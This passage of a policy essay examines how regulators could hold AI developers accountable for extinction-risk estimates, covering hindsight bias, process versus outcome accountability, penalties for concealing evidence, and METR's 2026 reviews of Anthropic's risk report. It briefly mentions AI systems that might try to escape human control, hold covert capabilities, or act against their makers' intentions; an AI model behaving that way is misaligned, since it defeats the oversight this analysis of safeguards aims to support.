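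In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison (Mackinnon, 2014, *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*). In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut the sentence of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to two years (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (Physics Today, 2015, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*).

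Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, attribute the original verdict to hindsight bias, since the court expected the men to have known more than they could have. That is plausible, but nobody can test it on a single trial. According to Eos, prosecutors accused the men of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public. A court could examine both charges without assuming that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. The appeal judges also knew how many people had died, but still acquitted six of the seven men.

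A forecaster who remembers L'Aquila has a reason to overstate the next risk, mainly because she could be punished for a low estimate. Suppose she believes a survivable disaster is 10% likely, and a panel will later double the odds of whichever outcome occurs. The panel will estimate the risk at 18.2% after a disaster and 5.3% otherwise. She expects its estimate to average 6.6%, so under the panel's scoring rule she should report that, which is below her true belief. But if she faces prison for a low estimate after a disaster and no penalty for a high estimate after no disaster, she will do better to overstate the risk.

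### Freezing the evidence and hiding the outcome

A regulator could seal a copy of everything the developer had on the reporting date, including its test results and internal estimates, and let the panel read only that. This would keep out later near misses and discoveries. In the example of the perfect panel, members who relied only on the evidence from 2026 could not tell whether AI had been hard to control, so they would say 9.9%, and the developer could honestly report the same.

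Freezing the file would exclude later evidence, which is one of the main advantages of waiting. If scientists proved in 2060 that the developer's safeguards could never have worked, the panel would have to ignore the proof. That is reasonable if the regulator wants to know what an honest developer should have believed in 2026, but the verdict would not be the best available estimate of the danger. The panel would also still know that humanity had survived, and Fischhoff's students could not disregard an outcome they knew even when he asked them to.

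Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether a precaution was adequate before they learn what happened. They doubt that a court could keep jurors from guessing that there had been an accident. With survivable disasters, a regulator could do better by giving the panel files on many systems, with the names removed, and saying only that disasters had followed some of them.

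Anyone who judges the estimate afterwards will know that humanity survived. A regulator could instead consult an AI model trained only on material written before the reporting date. Later events could not influence the model's answer, but the regulator would then have no need to wait decades to get it.

People can also reduce hindsight bias by writing down reasons why events might have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski cite experiments in which this helped, although no method they knew of removed the bias completely. Before giving a number, panel members could at least write down the most likely ways humanity might have gone extinct.

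### A verdict next year

The simplest way to avoid a panel of long-term survivors is to have the panel meet early. Suppose it judges the forecast one year after the report, while the forecast still runs to 2100. At a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, the developer has a 99.5% chance of surviving to collect its reward, and the money will still be useful. The panel will not know how the century ends, so hindsight can hardly affect its answer. Even if the panel learned within the year whether AI was hard to control, the developer's best report in the earlier example would be about 9.7%, provided the danger was spread evenly over the century.

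An early panel depends more on what the developer discloses. If the developer's private tests suggest a 5% risk and the public evidence suggests 1%, it can share the tests and report 5%, or hide them and report 1%. Its report matches the panel's verdict either way, so the regulator would need inspections and penalties for concealment. Waiting ten years would give whistleblowers and investigators more time to uncover the tests, and at a 5% risk, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving to see the verdict.

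Setting an early date also means that nobody scores the panel. Developers earn their reward by predicting the panel's estimate, so if the panel says 1% when the evidence supports 10%, the developers who share its mistake will earn the most. As with reciprocal scoring, the choice of members could largely determine the answer.

Regulators could test whether panels at least agree with one another. Hanson suggests having several independent teams grade academic papers from a century or two ago, then repeating this a decade or two later to see how much the grades change. Wide disagreement would be a good reason not to base pay on a single panel's verdict, but close agreement would be less informative because experts with the same training can make the same errors.

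Judges of past forecasts usually have an easier task than judges of an extinction estimate. Coefficient Giving describes how the technologist Richard Albright had eight experts grade 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, an old book of forecasts, on a five-point scale. The experts could check which technologies existed by then, and did not have to decide how likely each one had been.

*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes a stricter test for historians. They would predict what happened where records are missing, and their predictions would be checked against documents discovered or declassified later. A regulator could use such a test to choose panel members who are good at reconstructing what a company knew. But even complete records would not contain the true probability of extinction, so the test could not show whether those members estimated it correctly.

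## Judging how the estimate was made

A regulator can find out this year how a developer estimated the probability of extinction, but nobody can look up the true probability, now or in 2100. Outcome accountability means judging people by how things turned out, and process accountability means judging them by how they reached their estimate or decision. A bank uses outcome accountability if it cuts a loan officer's bonus when her borrowers default, and process accountability if it reads her files to see whether she checked their income.

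Process accountability is the only kind available before an extinction-level outcome, because another year of survival is little evidence of who was right, and after extinction nobody is left to judge. A regulator can read the developer's files within weeks of the developer signing its report, and can reward or punish the company while money still has its full value. Premise 1 of the original argument then no longer applies, because the payment doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens. Outcome bias can't affect the reviewer either, since she doesn't know the outcome.

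A scoring rule is supposed to elicit what the reporter believes. A process review gives the regulator a slightly different kind of number, because it tests whether the reported figure follows from the evidence. If a company's executives have a hunch that the risk is 5%, but all the company's documents support 0.5%, they can report 0.5% and pass.

### Experiments on the two kinds of accountability

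Psychologists used to favour process accountability because they worried that people who answer only for results become anxious, cling to failing projects and think less carefully. In a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, people judged the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, so things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Those who answered only for accuracy showed no such improvement. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared holding people accountable only for accuracy to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player without telling him how.

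Having to explain oneself virtually always influences how people make decisions, "but it's not always good", Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017). In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment. The audience's own views should also be unknown, because people who know them may simply work out what the audience wants to hear.

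The largest test of process and outcome accountability favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to answer for their accuracy, their process or both. Over ten months, they could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the volunteers received the same 90-minute training, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before.

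The outcome group received Brier scores and a ranking. The process group received a monthly mark out of 100. Half of the mark depended on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated the usefulness of each person's written reasoning. The third group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

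| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a reader changed her forecast after reading their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group (p < 0.001). A separate group of forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.411. If that comparison is fair, process accountability improved accuracy about 60% as much as outcome accountability did. It may not be fair, because the researchers recruited those forecasters differently and did not train them, although training made no significant difference in another comparison.

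Members of the process group explained their reasoning better and persuaded readers more often. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the reasoning. Good explanations matter in a risk report because officials have to understand and use it.

Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group pulled ahead only on later ones. Chang and colleagues attribute the outcome group's lead partly to learning from results. A forecaster of extinction never gets results to learn from, so she probably wouldn't gain this advantage. But the process group also learned how its questions had turned out, so the experiment doesn't show how well process accountability works without feedback.

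Smaller studies add to the doubts. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgment in fairly simple tasks but had no such advantage in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Estimating extinction risk is complex in this way, since a model's dangerous abilities matter much more if its safeguards are weak. Another study found the result stated in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

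All of these tasks had answers, which researchers used to measure accuracy. No experiment can show in the same way that process accountability makes forecasts of extinction more accurate. The case for using it on those forecasts is that rewarding accuracy can't work for them, and that a reviewer can catch some errors without knowing the answer.

### What a reviewer can check

| Check | What the reviewer asks for | Warning sign |
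|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Every step between the evidence and the number | A step with no stated reason |
| Missing evidence | The full list of tests, including abandoned ones | The report covers only the reassuring tests |
| Internal dissent | Confidential estimates from technical staff | Many put the risk far above the official figure |
| Internal forecasts | Drafts, budgets and plans that assume some level of risk | The company plans for more danger than it reports |
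| Sensitivity | The result when each input changes | A small change in one guess moves the total a great deal |
| Repetition | A second team's estimate from the same data | The two figures differ widely and nobody can say why |

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% chance that its new system will cause human extinction within ten years. The developer got this figure by multiplying three probabilities: a 10% chance that the system will try to escape human control, a 5% chance that the safeguards will fail to stop it, and a 20% chance that everyone will die if it escapes. The 5% comes from 40 trials in which the safeguards failed twice.

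The reviewer asks for the laboratory's records and finds 20 trials that the report doesn't mention. The safeguards failed in ten of them. Over all 60 trials they failed 12 times, or 20% of the time, which raises the total risk to 0.4%. She then finds a budget request in which the company's security team assumed a 30% chance that the system would try to escape. With both changes the risk is 1.2%, twelve times the reported figure.

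The developer may have good explanations, such as that the 20 trials were unrealistic or that security teams assume the worst when they ask for money. But it should have given them in the report, where others could dispute them. The reviewer has shown that the developer reached 0.1% by leaving out evidence of a higher risk, though she hasn't shown that the true risk is 1.2%. She could find this omission without waiting to see whether the forecast was right.

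The reviewer can do much less about the last input, the chance that everyone dies if the system gets loose, because no trial can measure it. With the developer's other two inputs unchanged, the total risk of extinction would be 0.01% if that chance were 2%, and 0.5% if it were 100%. The reviewer can make the developer print that range beside its own estimate of 0.1%, so that officials know how much the estimate depends on a guess.

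### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes some of these checks easier. It breaks the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, so a critic can say which one she disputes. It also lists limitations, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

A different part of the document, on AI systems that automate research, received the closest outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this danger. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

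METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also read the private version of the risk report and saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

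In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company reported that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

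Anthropic's public sentence may have been an honest statement of its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company felt. The omission mattered because the threshold also covers progress that the company expects, and a company at 1.97 and accelerating has little reason to expect to stay below two. No outsider could have found the omission by reading the public report alone. METR found it by comparing the public report with the internal one, the same check that the budget request failed in the example.

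METR was far from certain of its figure. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main estimate from a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Honest teams can therefore get widely different results from the repetition check, so a regulator should not treat every difference between them as a sign of deceit.

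Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say where a redaction affected its findings and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

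Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they covered commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster. In its share filing early that month, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The change came five days after METR published, but the timing alone doesn't show that the review caused it.

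The redactions would matter less if a public authority could read the evidence in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An inspector with legal powers could examine the company's secrets without passing them to its competitors.

The dispute concerned only an early-warning threshold for the pace of research, and nobody involved had estimated the probability of extinction. The dispute is good evidence that a reviewer with access can find an important omission within three months, but nobody has yet shown that a review can test such an estimate equally well.

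### Weak evidence for a conclusion that seems right

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report shows how a reviewer can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

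Some of that other evidence had arrived after Anthropic released the model, so METR was also relying on what had happened so far. A reviewer can check an estimate of a model's abilities this way when thousands of people are using the model, because failures would soon show, but she can't check a forecast of extinction this way.

Anthropic planned to correct the public version of its risk report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. For that work, Anthropic also shared an internal review of the report and results from its internal monitoring, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An internal review is especially useful because it can show a regulator which criticisms the company heard and left out.

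The closest equivalent for other developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their makers' intentions. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because METR assessed the danger itself, the study tested the companies' safeguards more than the honesty of any figure they had filed.

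### Reviewers whom the company invites

A company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, or stop inviting a strict one. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money, but it still depends on developers for access. The terms of that access have varied widely across its work at Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of the Mythos 5.1 model. A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August document.

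| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| October, misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Could redact it or veto publication, but did neither |
| November, automated research section | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information |

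A veto can distort the public record even if the company never uses it. If ten reviewers examine ten reports and companies block the three harshest reviews, the public sees seven fairly favorable ones and doesn't know about the rest. The November terms were better because they at least let METR disclose that something was missing.

METR published a finding that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is some evidence of METR's independence. But a regulator shouldn't have to rely on one organisation's integrity. It could assign reviewers itself, pay them from a fee on all developers, and give them a legal right to the files. The developer could still ask for redactions, but the regulator would decide whether to allow them.

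### Filling in forms and pleasing the reviewer

A developer could also satisfy a checklist without thinking harder about the danger. Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that blaming intelligence analysts for every missed attack and false alarm rewards "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". An AI company under the same pressure might produce hundreds of pages of procedure to protect itself from blame.

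In all three groups of the forecasting experiment, people who reported more use of the recommended methods made more accurate forecasts. This is partly reassuring, because it would be surprising if they had only claimed to use the methods. But careful people may simply be more likely both to report using the methods and to forecast accurately. The process group had the strongest reason to report using the methods, and it was still the least accurate of the three.

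A regulator should spend most of its effort on checks that are hard to satisfy with paperwork. A company can write a page of assumptions in an afternoon, but it can't as easily make a second team reach 0.1% from the complete test records, or make sixty engineers give the same answer in confidential interviews.

Conformity is harder to prevent. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising managers, found that accountability could push them away from the most accurate predictions and towards ones their own departments would accept. If a developer knows that its reviewer thinks the risk is about 1%, it can expect an easier review if it reports about 1%. Every developer might then file a similar number, and a regulator might mistake this for independent agreement.

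Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that the regulator should announce the review before the developer starts its estimate. The regulator should wait until the developer has filed the estimate, then choose a reviewer at random from people with differing views. The reviewer should grade the reasoning without giving her own estimate. This procedure would work better in a field with many qualified reviewers than in one where a few organisations do most of the work and publish their opinions.

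### A sound method and a wrong number

A developer can disclose everything, reason well and still be badly wrong about a risk. Shortly before the Challenger accident, even a careful analyst would probably have put the shuttle's risk at about a fifth of its real level, because nobody yet knew about some of the dangers. A second team working from the same files would have made the same mistake, so their agreement would not have been good evidence that the estimate was right.

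A reviewer can ask a developer to include an explicit allowance for unknown dangers. A developer that calculated a risk of 0.1% and applied the shuttle's factor of five would report 0.5%. Nobody knows whether the right factor for AI is two or two hundred, but an explicit allowance at least lets readers see the guess.

The regulator can also combine accountability for accuracy with accountability for process. In the experiment, individual forecasters who were accountable for both were about as accurate as those accountable for accuracy alone, and their reasoning persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's did. The regulator could score a developer's forecasts of incidents and other proxy events in the ordinary way, and use a process review for the steps from those events to extinction, which nobody can score.

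### Penalties for hiding evidence

A regulator that reviews how an estimate was made can punish a developer while everyone is still alive. Suppose leaving out the 20 bad trials would get a system approved six months earlier, which is worth $50 million to the developer. If the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the omission, a developer that cares only about money will hide the trials unless the fine is above $500 million. In general, the fine has to exceed the gain from hiding the evidence divided by the chance of getting caught.

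If the inspection comes within two years, the possibility of extinction hardly weakens the threat of a penalty. Even a developer that believed the risk of extinction was 5% a year would see about a 90% chance that it would survive to pay.

Raising the chance of discovery works better than raising the fine. At a 1% chance, the fine would have to be above $5 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. At 50%, a fine above $100 million would be enough. Rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and automatic logs that the developer can't edit would all help. The regulator could also withdraw its approval of the system, which would take away what the company gained by hiding the trials.

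The penalty has to be for concealment, never for a high number. A developer that discloses the 20 trials and argues that they were unrealistic should not be penalized, even if the reviewer disagrees. If the penalty were the same for disclosing a 1.2% estimate as for concealing it, the developer would have no reason to disclose.

Even a well-designed penalty gives a company a reason not to create awkward evidence. General Motors told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and an AI developer could tell its engineers not to write down probabilities or run tests they expect to fail. A regulator can partly prevent this by requiring every developer to run specified tests and by treating a missing record as a failed check. It can also interview engineers separately, with each legally required to answer truthfully. An engineer who privately thinks the risk is 5% might still say 0.5%, and no inspector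 could prove she was lying. But she would have to give reasons for the lower figure to someone who had read the same test results.
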